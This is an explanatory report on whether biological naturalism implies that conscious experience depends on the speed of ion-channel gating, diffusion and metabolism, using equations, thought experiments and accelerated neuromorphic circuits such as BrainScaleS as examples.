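# Does experience depend on the speed of living tissue? Biological naturalism and the rates of ion channels, diffusion and metabolism

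## What does it mean to say that experience depends on the speed of living tissue?

Biological naturalism is a family of views on which consciousness depends on the biology of living things and not only on how a system is organised. Its defenders mostly use it to question whether digital computers could be conscious. A less familiar case is a machine that shares the brain's dynamics but not its chemistry or speed. Suppose engineers build an electronic circuit whose voltages follow the same equations as the neurons of a particular human brain, cell for cell, but about a thousand times faster. (Accelerated circuits of this type exist, on a far smaller scale.) The circuit is made of transistors and capacitors. It has no metabolism, no diffusing transmitter molecules and no ion channels, the protein pores that let charged atoms cross a cell's membrane.

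A biological naturalist will presumably deny that this circuit is conscious, but it is not obvious why. They might object to the transistors, to the speed, or to the transistors while treating the speed as a mere symptom. Slowing the circuit to the brain's pace would answer an objection to its speed but not one to its transistors.

### Functionalism and biological naturalism

In this report, "consciousness" and "experience" mean the same thing. An organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, a definition from the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974). The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) starts from this definition in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* and adds that what the organism feels need not be an emotion. For example, it probably feels like something to be a bat, but probably not to be a stone.

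Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states are organised and interact, not on what the system is made of. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes wincing, avoidance and the wish for it to stop. Any material that can support the whole pattern of such roles can support a mind. Computational functionalism is the stronger view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. Computation here usually means what a digital computer does, which is to manipulate a finite set of symbols by fixed rules. The difference between the two views matters for questions of speed, because a functionalist need not think that the relevant organisation is computational and can still hold that timing matters. Seth lists some things brains do that may not be computational in this sense, including continuous electromagnetic fields,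 freely diffusing neurotransmitters and fine-grained timing relations.

Biological naturalism is harder to define. Christian de Weerd, in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, identifies several definitions and shows that each raises different problems for its defenders. In Seth's main wording, consciousness is a property of "only, but not necessarily all, living systems". Being alive is then necessary for consciousness, so disputes about machine consciousness become disputes about artificial life. De Weerd adds that many of the properties biological naturalists appeal to, including metabolism, do not obviously require a system to be alive. John Searle, who introduced the term, used it more broadly for an account of how conscious states arise from lower-level processes in the brain. Other writers define the view in opposition to functionalism, as the claim that some non-functional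 property of biological matter, perhaps an intrinsic one, contributes to consciousness. But a supposedly non-functional property may turn out to have a functional description at a finer grain, and de Weerd thinks most biological naturalists are functionalists about fine-grained biological functions.

The remaining definition is the most useful for a question about speed. From here on, "biological naturalism" therefore means the family of views on which some biological property is necessary for consciousness, at least under the actual laws of nature. This is close to what Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, calls the biological requirement, the claim that having an experience requires having a biological state.

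Saad reaches this formulation by discarding stronger ones. One often-discussed claim is that every experience is identical with a biological state, but a dualist can reject that and still hold that only biological states give rise to experience. Saad therefore considers the weaker claim that every experience has a biological base, meaning a biological state that is enough, given the laws of nature, to produce it. This still leaves out two kinds of view. On a hybrid view, the base is partly biological and partly something else, such as a relation between the brain and the objects it perceives. On a tethering view, the base is not biological at all, but under the actual laws only a biological system can be in that state. The biological requirement covers both, since on either view there is no experience without biology.

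Someone with a tethering view could hold that experience consists in a pattern of activity with a certain timing, that nothing in the pattern is biological as such, and that living tissue happens to be the only material able to produce it. Timing would then matter to experience itself, while biology would matter only because nothing else can produce the pattern. Whether other materials could produce it is partly an engineering question.

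Kleiner (2025), in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, suspects that most of the properties in this debate are not unique to living systems. His examples include fine-grained timing and continuous dynamics, which he notes are already used in BrainScaleS, a brain-inspired electronic system. He proposes defining biological naturalism as the denial that any formal description captures what it is to be capable of experience. This avoids tying the view to a feature that machines might later acquire. But a set of equations with its rate constants filled in is also a formal description, so on Kleiner's definition no specification of speeds could be what makes an organism conscious. Using this definition would settle a large part of the report's question in advance, which is a reason not to use it here.

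Kleiner's worry also affects speed on the weaker definition. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports a simple form of Seth's arguments, due to the philosopher Leonard Dung: only living systems can have some feature F; F is necessary for consciousness; therefore only living systems can be conscious. If F is "running at the brain's pace", the first premise is false, because engineers can build a circuit that runs at that pace. Speed therefore cannot be the biological property that biological naturalists are looking for. It could be a further condition alongside that property, a consequence of it, or the benefit it confers.

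Two recent classifications help with the last of these. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, distinguish views on which biology matters because of what it is made of (Type A) from views on which it matters because it can process information in ways nothing else can (Type B). Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, draws a similar distinction between the view that computers cannot match the broad abilities of conscious animals and the view that they can, but still lack some low-level process that consciousness needs. On a Type B view, the speed of an ion channel matters only because of what it enables the brain to do, while on a Type A view the speed could matter in itself. Klatzmann and Doerig illustrate Type A with an AND gate, a device that switches on only when both its inputs are on, which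 can be built from wires or water pipes. The two gates do the same computation in different materials and at very different speeds, so speed is one of the differences that could matter on a Type A view.

### Analog circuits and digital simulations

A digital simulation of a neuron is a calculation. The computer stores the cell's voltage as a number, works out from the equations what the number should be a fraction of a millisecond later, stores the result and repeats. Time inside the simulation is just another number, and nothing ties it to the clock on the wall. An analog circuit has no such steps. A capacitor holds an actual voltage, currents flow on and off it through transistors, and the designer picks the components so that the voltage changes by the same law as the voltage across a cell membrane. In the simplest case that law is

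$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -g\,(V - E) + I$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $C$ the capacitance, $g$ the conductance through which charge leaks away, $E$ the resting voltage and $I$ the incoming current. The ratio $C/g$ is the time constant, the time $V$ takes to cover about 63% of the way to its new value after a step change in the input. A membrane with a time constant of 10 milliseconds and a circuit with a time constant of 10 microseconds trace the same curve, the circuit a thousand times faster. Its pace is a physical fact about its components, in a way that the pace of simulated time is not.

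This makes the circuit a harder case for biological naturalists than a program would be. Critics often object that a program that simulates something does not produce it, just as a computer simulation of rain does not make anything wet. Seth accepts this objection but allows that analog models, which share more of the causal properties of what they model, come closer to being implementations. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano goes further. He holds that consciousness is a process unfolding in continuous time, so digital systems cannot support it, but artificial systems with continuous dynamics eventually might. The accelerated circuit has continuous dynamics, so someone can hold that consciousness needs real, continuous time without objecting to the circuit's speed.

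(Whether continuity matters in the first place is a separate dispute. Klatzmann and Doerig grant that brains are continuous and digital computers are not, and reply that the same is true of the atmosphere, whose storms digital models capture well enough to be useful. Pointing out a difference does not show that consciousness turns on it.)

### Five ways in which speed could matter

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has argued that consciousness requires warm blood. His reason, as de Weerd explains it, has a lot to do with speed: warm nerve cells conduct signals faster and recover sooner after firing, and a steady temperature keeps the brain's feedback loops stable. De Weerd reasonably concludes that a machine would then need the speed and the stability, and that warm blood would be only one way to get them. But the loops might need to be fast relative to other processes in the same brain,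 relative to whatever the animal is hunting, or simply in metres per second. Humphrey's proposal would have different consequences for machines in each case.

"Experience depends on speed" has at least five readings. The sorting is the report's own.

The weakest reading is *order dependence*, on which experience depends only on the sequence of states, whatever the time between them. If a computer simulation of a brain were conscious, an operator could then pause it every night for a year without changing its experience. Computational functionalists are drawn to this reading because, as Seth notes, only order matters for the kind of computation that digital computers do.

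Under *ratio dependence*, experience depends on how fast the system's processes run relative to one another. Doubling the speed of every process in a brain would not change experience, but doubling the speed of the ion channels while the transmitter molecules diffused at their old rate might change it a great deal. Views that stress interaction across scales fit this position. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes brain processes, from ion channels up to whole-brain rhythms, as so densely coupled that a change at one scale alters the whole computation, and suggests that consciousness may require this style of organisation "whatever the substrate".

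*Environment dependence* means that experience depends on how fast the system runs relative to its surroundings. If a person's brain ran a thousand times faster than normal in an ordinary room, one second of a friend's speech would seem to last almost seventeen minutes, and the person would hardly experience it as someone talking.

The remaining two readings are easy to confuse. *Absolute-rate dependence* is the claim that experience depends on how fast the processes run in seconds, measured where the system is. If it is true, channels that open in a microsecond might not support experience even though channels that take a millisecond do, and even if everything else in the brain and the world were sped up to match. *Process dependence* is the claim that experience depends on a kind of physical process, which has its own range of speeds. Beer, for example, takes days to ferment because yeast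 takes days. A chemist who makes the same alcohol in an hour without yeast has not fermented anything, but the reason is the missing yeast rather than the speed.

One imaginary case shows that the readings come apart. Take a sealed room in which everything runs at half speed: the occupant's ion channels and heartbeat, the kettle, the sound of the radio, the light from the lamp. A caesium clock hidden in a box is the one exception, and it keeps ordinary seconds. The occupant's brain goes through the same states in the same order. Write $r_i$ for the rates of the processes in the brain and $e_k$ for those in the surroundings. Every ratio $r_i/r_j$ is what it was, and so is every ratio $r_i/e_k$, because the top and the bottom of each fraction have both halved. Only the rates $r_i$ themselves, in seconds by the hidden clock, have changed. If order, ratio or environment dependence is the whole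 truth about speed, the occupant's experience is just as it was before. If absolute-rate dependence is true, it may be different, or gone. As for process dependence, the channels are still protein pores with ions passing through them, so it gives no reason to expect a difference, unless slowing the room takes a change in the laws of nature, in which case biological naturalism as defined above has no verdict to offer. (Time dilation is not a real-life version of the room. On a fast spaceship a caesium clock next to the brain slows down as well, so the rates measured there stay the same.)

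The occupant would also report nothing unusual. They would answer every question in the same words, at half speed by a clock they cannot see. Absolute-rate dependence therefore faces an objection that Klatzmann and Doerig raise against Type A views. They argue that tests of consciousness ultimately rely on what subjects say and do, so no test can support a factor that affects neither. They concede that such a view could still be true. But its defenders would have to support it with a general theory of what consciousness is, because no experiment inside the room could support it.

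The accelerated circuit is a more complicated case than the room because it differs from a brain in several of these respects at once. It keeps the order of events, and how many of the ratios it keeps depends on how much of the brain's activity its equations cover. Its timing is far out of step with events in an ordinary room, though engineers could feed it a suitably accelerated world. Its absolute rates and internal processes also differ from the brain's. A biological naturalist could therefore try to rule it out on several grounds, and we have to ask which of the five readings the arguments for each version of the view require. If they require only process dependence, slowing the circuit a thousandfold would not make it more likely to be conscious.

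## What sets the speed of ion channels, diffusion and metabolism?

A neuron signals by letting ions, mostly sodium and potassium, flow through channels in its membrane. It passes the signal on by releasing transmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap to the next cell. It then spends energy pumping the ions back. How fast the channels open and close depends on how much energy the channel protein needs to change shape. The speed of diffusion depends on the distance and on how viscous the fluid is, and the speed of pumping depends on the pump protein and its fuel supply. Heat is the easiest way to speed up all three processes, but it speeds them up by different amounts.

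### Gating

An ion channel is a protein that changes shape. In a voltage-gated channel, an electrically charged part of the protein moves when the voltage across the membrane changes, which opens or shuts the pore. To switch between its open and shut shapes, the protein must pass through shapes of higher energy, and it gets over this energy barrier only when random knocks from the molecules around it supply enough energy at once. *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* describes one model in which the moving part meets four such barriers, one for each charge that matters for gating.

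The Eyring equation gives the average rate of such crossings:

$$k = \frac{k_B T}{h}\,e^{-\Delta G^{\ddagger}/RT}$$

Here $k$ is the number of crossings per second, $T$ the absolute temperature and $\Delta G^{\ddagger}$ the height of the barrier, while $k_B$, $h$ and $R$ are the Boltzmann, Planck and gas constants. The factor in front of the exponential is, loosely, the number of attempts per second, about 6.5 × 10¹² at body temperature. The exponential is the fraction of attempts that succeed. With a barrier of 58 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol), about a thousand succeed each second, or one per millisecond. This is only a rough figure, because the equation comes from the chemistry of small molecules, and a large protein embedded in a fatty membrane probably makes fewer attempts. Because the barrier is in the exponent, lowering it by 18 kJ/mol would make the crossing a thousand times faster.

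The older Arrhenius equation, $k = A\,e^{-E_a/RT}$, has nearly the same form, with a constant $A$ that experimenters fit to their data. The activation energy $E_a$ measures how steeply the rate climbs with temperature. Physiologists usually express this sensitivity as a Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10 °C.

The standard mathematical description of gating comes from work on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, held the voltage across the membrane at a chosen value and measured how the flow of each ion changed over time. Nobody had yet identified channel proteins. They supposed that potassium can cross at a site only when four similar particles have all moved into the right position there, and wrote $n$ for the fraction of particles in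 that position. The membrane's conductance to potassium is then proportional to $n^4$, and $n$ changes according to

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \phi\,\big[\alpha_n(V)\,(1-n) - \beta_n(V)\,n\big], \qquad \phi = 3^{(T-6.3)/10}$$

where $\alpha_n$ is the rate at which particles move into position, $\beta_n$ the rate at which they move out, and both depend on the voltage $V$. The factor $\phi$ corrects for temperature, with $T$ in degrees Celsius. It equals 1 at 6.3 °C, the temperature for which they fitted the rates, and triples with every 10 degrees of warming. Similar equations govern the sodium conductance. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the story about particles was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane", but the equations reproduced the shape of the nerve impulse well, and modellers still use them.

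The time constant of $n$ is $1/[\phi(\alpha_n+\beta_n)]$, which depends on voltage as well as temperature, so a channel has no single opening time even at a fixed temperature. In one fibre at 6–7 °C, Hodgkin and Huxley measured a time constant of 1.05 milliseconds after a voltage step of 109 millivolts and 5.25 milliseconds after a step of 10 millivolts.

Later measurements showed a much wider range. Ranjan, Logette and colleagues (2019), in *A Kinetic Map of the Homomeric Voltage-Gated Potassium Channel (Kv) Family*, put the rat genes for 40 potassium channels into cultured hamster cells, one gene to each cell line, and recorded from more than 18,700 cells at 15, 25 and 35 °C. One well-studied channel, Kv1.1, opened at 25 °C with a time constant of 4.7 milliseconds at weak voltages and 0.7 milliseconds at the strongest. If the voltage stayed high, the channel shut again with a time constant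 of a few hundred milliseconds, then took most of a second to recover. The fastest and slowest of these steps in a single protein differ by a factor of about 1,200, so anyone who says that consciousness needs channels that work at the brain's speed has to specify which step they mean.

Q10 also varies between channels and with temperature. According to *Thermosensory Roles of G Protein‐Coupled Receptors and Other Cellular Factors in Animals*, channels typically open and close with a Q10 between 2.4 and 4, so Hodgkin and Huxley's value of 3 is a fair middle figure. But Ranjan and colleagues found values from about 2 to 8 for the opening of different potassium channels. For Kv1.1, the value was about 5 from 15 to 25 °C and between 3 and 4 from 25 to 35 °C. A constant Q10 of 3 is therefore an idealisation that is good enough for estimates over about ten degrees but risky over larger ranges.

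Warming also changes what some channels do, not just how fast they do it. Under sustained voltage, Kv1.1 hardly shut at all at 15 °C, but its current fell by 74% at 35 °C. Kv7.1 carried current at the lower temperatures and none at 35 °C, though the hamster cells lack some of the partner proteins that these channels have in the body. In *Cold and warmth intensify pain-linked sodium channel gating effects and persistent currents*, warming sodium channels from 15 to 35 °C lowered by 5 to 10 millivolts the voltage at which half of them open.

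### Diffusion

A molecule in water goes nowhere in particular. Collisions send it left as often as right, so it gets away from its starting point only by chance, and its typical distance from there grows with the square root of the time. Along one dimension, the time to cover a distance $x$ is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{x^2}{2D}$$

where $D$, the diffusion coefficient, says how freely the molecule moves. For a small molecule in water, 1 µm²/ms is a convenient round number. The gap between two neurons at a synapse is about 20 nanometres wide, and a molecule with this $D$ crosses it in 0.2 microseconds. Covering 10 micrometres, about the width of a small cell body, takes 50 milliseconds. A millimetre takes 500 seconds, which is over eight minutes.

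The round number is a little high for a real synapse. *Nanoscale diffusion in the synaptic cleft and beyond* reports a measured diffusion coefficient of 0.46 µm²/ms for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, inside the gap. *Synaptic Efficacy as a Function of Ionotropic Receptor Distribution*, a computer model of the synapse, uses 0.4 µm²/ms and cites theoretical values from 0.2 to 1. With the measured value, the crossing takes 0.43 microseconds, more than a thousand times shorter than the fastest opening time of Kv1.1. So diffusion across the gap contributes almost nothing to the delay at a synapse. Diffusion becomes the slow step when a substance has to spread through a whole cell or the surrounding tissue.

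Textbook physics gives the coefficient as

$$D = \frac{k_B T}{6\pi\eta r}$$

for a sphere of radius $r$ in a fluid of viscosity $\eta$. No energy barrier appears in this formula, and heat therefore has a much weaker effect on diffusion than on gating. Warming water from 27 to 37 °C raises $T$ by about 3% and lowers the viscosity by about a fifth. Together these changes raise $D$ by a factor of about 1.3.

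Temperature also has a relatively weak effect on how fast ions pass through an open channel. *Thermosensory Roles* gives a Q10 of 1.2 to 1.5 for a channel's maximum conductance, far below its figures for opening and closing. Hodgkin and Huxley had found in the squid that temperature strongly affected how quickly the sodium conductance rose but had little effect on how high it went. They thought this reasonable if the moving particles control sodium's access to the membrane but don't carry it across.

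Diffusion can also become the limit when a protein gets fast enough. *A contribution to the history of the proton channel* describes recordings from channels that carry hydrogen ions. The flow of ions had a Q10 of about 2.5 at 20 °C, but by 45 °C it behaved as if only diffusion through the surrounding water limited it. Beyond that point, a faster channel would not increase the flow, because the ions could not reach it any sooner.

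To make diffusion a thousand times faster, the fluid would have to be a thousand times less viscous than water, making it far less viscous than air. Alternatively, every distance would have to shrink by a factor of about 32, the square root of a thousand. The synaptic gap would then be about 0.6 nanometres wide, roughly the size of a glutamate molecule, and the 10-micrometre cell body would shrink to a third of a micrometre.

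### Metabolism

Each impulse lets some sodium into the cell and some potassium out. If nothing reversed this, the concentration differences that drive the currents would fade and the neuron would stop firing. The sodium-potassium pump, a protein in the membrane, restores these differences. It binds three sodium ions inside the cell, splits a molecule of ATP (the cell's main energy carrier), changes shape and releases the sodium outside. It then binds two potassium ions and carries them in as it returns to its original shape. *The Na+/K+-ATPase generically enables deterministic bursting in class I neurons* notes that this exchange of three charges for two means the pump itself generates a current.

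Textbook figures put the pump's speed on the order of a hundred cycles a second at body temperature, so one pump moves a few hundred sodium ions a second, while an open channel could pass around ten million. This mismatch does no harm, because channels open only briefly and a single impulse hardly changes the concentrations in most neurons. According to *The electrogenicity of the Na+/K+-ATPase poses challenges for computation*, a pump that responds only to ion concentrations acts almost like a constant current during an impulse, because the concentrations change much more slowly. Metabolism therefore limits how much a neuron can fire over seconds and minutes, but affects the timing of any one impulse much less.

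Like a channel, the pump has to cross energy barriers, and its response to temperature is hard to sum up in one number. *A computer model of lens structure and function* cites a Q10 between 1.8 and 2 from studies of the lens of the eye. But *Partial Reactions of the Na,K-ATPase* measured an activation energy of about 173 kJ/mol for pumps in artificial vesicles between 5 and 15 °C, equivalent to a Q10 of about 13. Both figures may be right, since they come from different preparations and the vesicles were very cold, but a Q10 from one temperature range can't safely be applied to another.

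Energy supply also limits how often neurons can fire. According to *Metabolic starvation–induced cell swelling drives solid stress in tumors*, ion pumps use roughly 20–30% of a resting cell's ATP, a figure for cells in general. Neurons use more, because every impulse adds to the pumps' work. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, around a fifth of what a resting body uses. If half of that powers signalling, a brain that fired a thousand times as many impulses per second, with the same energy per impulse, would need 10 kilowatts for signalling. That would heat a 1.4-kilogram brain by about 2 °C every second unless the blood carried the heat away. The neurons would also need a thousand times as many pumps, or pumps that worked a thousand times faster.

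The energy each impulse uses varies somewhat with how well the channels' speeds match. Sodium flowing in raises the voltage and potassium flowing out lowers it, so when both flow at once they partly cancel and the neuron wastes energy. In the simulated cortical neuron of *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials*, warming made the sodium channels shut sooner and reduced the waste. When the modellers warmed the rest of the cell but kept the time constant for this shutting fixed, the waste grew. *Energy demands of diverse spiking cells from the neocortex, hippocampus, and thalamus* likewise found that the energy used per impulse was lowest at the higher temperatures in its simulated cells. Both results come from simulations and depend on the Q10 values used.

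### What happens if the tissue gets warmer?

If gating has a Q10 of 3 and diffusion a Q10 of 1.3, warming brain tissue by 10 °C multiplies the ratio of gating speed to diffusion speed by 3/1.3, or about 2.3. A fever of 39 °C raises this ratio by about 18%, and people with fevers are still conscious. So ratio dependence cannot plausibly require exact ratios. Its defenders need to say how much drift is acceptable, and between which processes.

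Ratios shift inside the membrane as well. *Breakdown of accommodation in nerve*, a model based on human data, uses a Q10 of 2.2 for the opening of sodium channels and 2.9 for their shutting under sustained voltage. Ten degrees of warming then makes the channels shut about a third faster relative to how fast they open. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations contain a more general shift. The voltage obeys

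$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -I_{\text{ion}}(V,n,m,h)$$

where $C$ is the membrane's capacitance, $I_{\text{ion}}$ is the total current through the channels, and $m$ and $h$ describe the sodium channels as $n$ describes the potassium ones. Warming multiplies the rates of $n$, $m$ and $h$ by $\phi$ but leaves $C$ and the maximum conductances alone. Now measure time in units that shrink as the gates speed up, by writing $s = \phi t$. The gating equations return to their cold form, and the voltage equation becomes

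$$\phi C\,\frac{dV}{ds} = -I_{\text{ion}}(V,n,m,h)$$

The warm membrane behaves like a cold one with $\phi$ times the capacitance, except that it runs faster. Hodgkin and Huxley used this equivalence to avoid recalculating their tables for each temperature. Warming speeds up the gates, but the membrane still charges at its old pace. If the mismatch grows too large, the sodium channels shut and the potassium channels open before the voltage has time to rise, and the impulse fails.

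How soon that happens depends on the rate law. Miller, Pahlavan and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating the thermodynamic effects of temperature and pressure on modeling neuronal gating*, simulated the Hodgkin-Huxley model with a modified version of the Eyring equation. The model fired fastest at 16 °C and stopped firing above 21 °C. (The squid is a cold-water animal, and these limits do not carry over to mammals. The later section on living nervous systems takes up what happens when researchers cool and warm real ones.)

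With a constant Q10 of 3, the warming that would give gating the accelerated circuit's thousandfold speed-up is

$$\Delta T = 10 \times \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 3} \approx 63\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

which takes a human brain from 37 °C to about 100 °C. The channels would not survive. *Metabolic modeling identifies determinants of thermal growth responses in Arabidopsis thaliana*, a plant study, assumes that at 100 °C only one in a million copies of a typical enzyme is still folded. That is a modelling assumption for proteins without their own measurements, but anyone who has boiled an egg has seen the general effect. Diffusion, meanwhile, would have sped up only about fivefold if its Q10 stayed at 1.3.

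The figure of 63 °C is probably too low, because under the Arrhenius equation the Q10 falls as the temperature rises. A process with a Q10 of 3 just below body temperature would have to reach about 120 °C to run a thousand times faster. Miller and colleagues also argue that channel rates rise to an optimum temperature and then fall, for reasons other than unfolding. Their average values for sodium channels put the optimum at about 38 °C. I would not rely on that number, since another set of values in the same paper gives 58 °C. But if there is an optimum, heat alone may never produce the thousandfold increase, even in a channel that stayed intact.

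A different protein might open and close faster. According to the Eyring equation, lowering the energy barrier by 18 kJ/mol would allow a thousandfold speed-up at 37 °C, and opening and closing would speed up equally if only the top of the barrier were lowered. It is unclear whether any protein could have such a low barrier and still respond properly to voltage. Some microbes live in water at around 100 °C, so proteins can stay intact at that temperature, but these microbes' enzymes tend to be stiffer and to work at fairly ordinary speeds there, which makes them a weak precedent for much faster proteins. A faster channel also would not make the transmitter diffuse faster or reduce the energy the pumps need.

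The speeds of these processes therefore vary, but only within limits. On the idealised figures, warming from 0 to 45 °C speeds up gating about 140 times and diffusion only about three times, and no single neuron works well across that whole range. Pressure can slow gating somewhat further, by a factor of two to six at the bottom of the Mariana Trench on the figures that Miller and colleagues give for channels. Heating a neuron's existing parts could not come close to speeding up the whole neuron a thousandfold.

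If process dependence is true, the rates of ion channels, diffusion and metabolism set a rough upper limit on how fast a conscious brain could run. The limit comes from folded proteins, water and the supply of ATP, so it does not apply to a circuit of transistors.

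## How does a fast analog circuit differ from a brain whose physics has been sped up?

Heating a brain cannot speed it up evenly, because ion-channel gating responds to heat much more than diffusion does. The thought experiment of rescaled physics ignores that difficulty and stipulates that every process in the brain, down to the smallest, runs a thousand times faster. The accelerated circuit gets its speed by quite different means and keeps only some of the ratios between the rates of the brain's processes, although it looks like a real-life version of rescaled physics.

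### Multiplying every rate by the same factor

The derivation in this part is the report's own, though each step uses textbook physics. Let $x$ stand for the complete state of a system: every voltage, every concentration, the position of every gate. Suppose it changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x)$$

and multiply the right-hand side by a constant $\lambda$, the acceleration factor:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda f(x)$$

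If $x(t)$ solves the first equation, then $x(\lambda t)$ solves the second, because differentiating $x(\lambda t)$ brings out a factor of $\lambda$. The second system passes through the same states in the same order and reaches each one in $1/\lambda$ of the time. Because $\lambda$ multiplies every rate, a process that was five times as fast as another still is. Any delay in the system, such as a signal's travel time down a nerve fibre, has to shrink by the same factor, and any input from outside has to arrive $\lambda$ times faster.

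Noise needs a different factor. Ion channels open partly at random, and, as with a diffusing molecule, many small random pushes over a time $\Delta t$ add up to a typical displacement of $\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. The fast system has only $\Delta t/\lambda$ in which to be pushed equally far, so its noise must have a strength $\sigma'$ such that

$$\sigma'\sqrt{\Delta t/\lambda} = \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \sigma' = \sqrt{\lambda}\,\sigma$$

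A thousandfold speed-up requires noise about 32 times larger. Noise a thousand times larger would make the neurons fire more erratically than the originals, and unchanged noise would make them fire too regularly.

So far this is only mathematics, and it leaves open what would have to change in the matter itself. In quantum mechanics, the energy of a system sets how quickly its state changes:

$$i\hbar\,\frac{d\psi}{dt} = H\psi$$

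Here $\psi$ is the state, $H$ is the total energy, and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. If $\hbar$ stays the same, making everything happen $\lambda$ times faster requires multiplying $H$ by $\lambda$. That means multiplying every energy in the system by $\lambda$, including the energies of chemical bonds, the energy barriers in channel proteins and the thermal energy $k_BT$.

The formulas for gating and diffusion confirm this. In the Eyring equation, raising the barrier and the thermal energy by the same factor $\lambda$ leaves the fraction of successful attempts unchanged, while the number of attempts per second, $k_BT/h$, rises by a factor of $\lambda$. Diffusion also speeds up by a factor of $\lambda$, because the diffusion coefficient is proportional to $k_BT$ and the viscosity stays the same. Viscosity has units of energy per volume multiplied by time, so the increase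 in energy cancels the decrease in time. Ordinary heating raises the thermal energy without raising the barriers to match.

A brain whose physics ran 1,000 times faster would have a temperature of about 310,000 kelvin, but its proteins would stay folded because the forces holding them together would be 1,000 times stronger. If electrons kept their usual charge, a resting potential of −65 millivolts would become −65 volts. The brain would use 20 megawatts instead of 20 watts, because each event would take 1,000 times the energy and happen 1,000 times as often. Electrons would have a thousandth of their usual mass. Light inside the brain would also travel 1,000 times faster, because it would cross the same distances in a thousandth of the time.

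Nobody can rescale the physics of real matter in this way, because the strength of a chemical bond depends on the mass and charge of the electron, which are the same in every laboratory. The sealed room described earlier, where everything except a hidden caesium clock runs at half speed, is an example of rescaled physics with $\lambda = 1/2$. The occupant's electrons would need twice their normal mass, while the electrons in the clock kept theirs. The room would therefore require a change in the laws of nature, so biological naturalists need not take a position on it.

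Physicists define the second by counting 9,192,631,770 oscillations of the radiation from a caesium atom. If every process in the universe sped up by the same factor, caesium atoms would speed up too, so an ion channel that took a millisecond to open would still take a millisecond. Arguably nothing would have changed except the description. If experience depends on absolute rates, then, it depends on the ratio between the rates of the brain's processes and the rate of a process like the caesium oscillation, which is set only by the basic constants of physics.

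### Time dilation

There is one way to slow everything in a brain by the same factor without changing any laws. According to special relativity, a clock moving past an observer at speed $v$ runs slow, as judged by that observer, by the factor

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The same goes for the ion channels, diffusing molecules and metabolism of anyone travelling with the clock. For a factor of 1,000, the traveller would have to move at about 150 metres per second less than the speed of light. Ignoring the acceleration, which would be lethal, someone who left Earth at that speed and returned after an hour by their own watch would find that about six weeks had passed at home.

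Suppose absolute-rate dependence referred to rates as judged by an outside observer. The traveller's brain would then run a thousand times too slowly for experience, as judged from Earth. But during the steady part of the flight, the traveller can just as correctly judge that the brains on Earth are running slowly. A third observer moving at another speed would get a third rate for each brain. None of these is the brain's real rate, so whether a person is conscious would depend on which observer was judging.

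The view only makes sense if it refers to proper time, which is time measured by a clock that travels with the brain. The traveller lives through one ordinary hour by that clock, so time dilation does not support the idea that experience survives a change of absolute rate.

### How BrainScaleS gets its speed

Electronic circuits can run through a neuron's dynamics faster than the neuron does, as measured by a local clock, without any change in the laws of nature. The best-documented examples are the two generations of BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University and its partner institutions. Both are neuromorphic hardware, meaning electronic devices that imitate networks of neurons.

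Petrovici, Vogginger and colleagues (2014), in *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms*, describe the first generation of BrainScaleS. It has 196,608 neuron circuits and 44 million synapses on an eight-inch silicon wafer, left whole rather than cut into separate chips as usual. It runs about 10,000 times faster than biology and can be set to run between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. The second generation, BrainScaleS-2, has 512 neuron circuits on each chip and normally runs 1,000 times faster than biology. Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, stress that "no differential equation gets solved" while the network runs, since the capacitors' voltages follow the neuron model directly.

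The model has more in it than the simple leaking membrane introduced earlier, but much less than Hodgkin and Huxley's equations. It is known as the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model, or AdEx:

$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -g\,(V-E) + g\,\Delta\, e^{(V-V_T)/\Delta} - w + I$$

$$\tau_w\,\frac{dw}{dt} = a\,(V-E) - w$$

The first term is the leak. The second makes the voltage rise steeply once it passes a threshold $V_T$, and $\Delta$ sets how abruptly this happens. The current $w$ builds up when the neuron is active and makes it harder for the neuron to fire again. The parameter $a$ sets the strength of this effect, and $\tau_w$ is its time constant. When the voltage reaches a ceiling, the circuit sends a spike (its version of a nerve impulse), resets the voltage and adds a fixed amount to $w$.

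These equations contain no gates. According to *A unified model library maps how neuromodulation reshapes the excitability landscape*, the exponential term mimics the opening of sodium channels. In a similar model in *Impact of sub and supra-threshold adaptation currents in networks of spiking neurons*, the slow variable accounts for channels with slow dynamics, such as some potassium channels. A more detailed circuit could represent each gate with its own voltage, and Petrovici and colleagues mention earlier hardware that replicated Hodgkin-Huxley neurons in detail. The imaginary circuit that copies a human brain could therefore include the timing of gating, though it would still have no channels.

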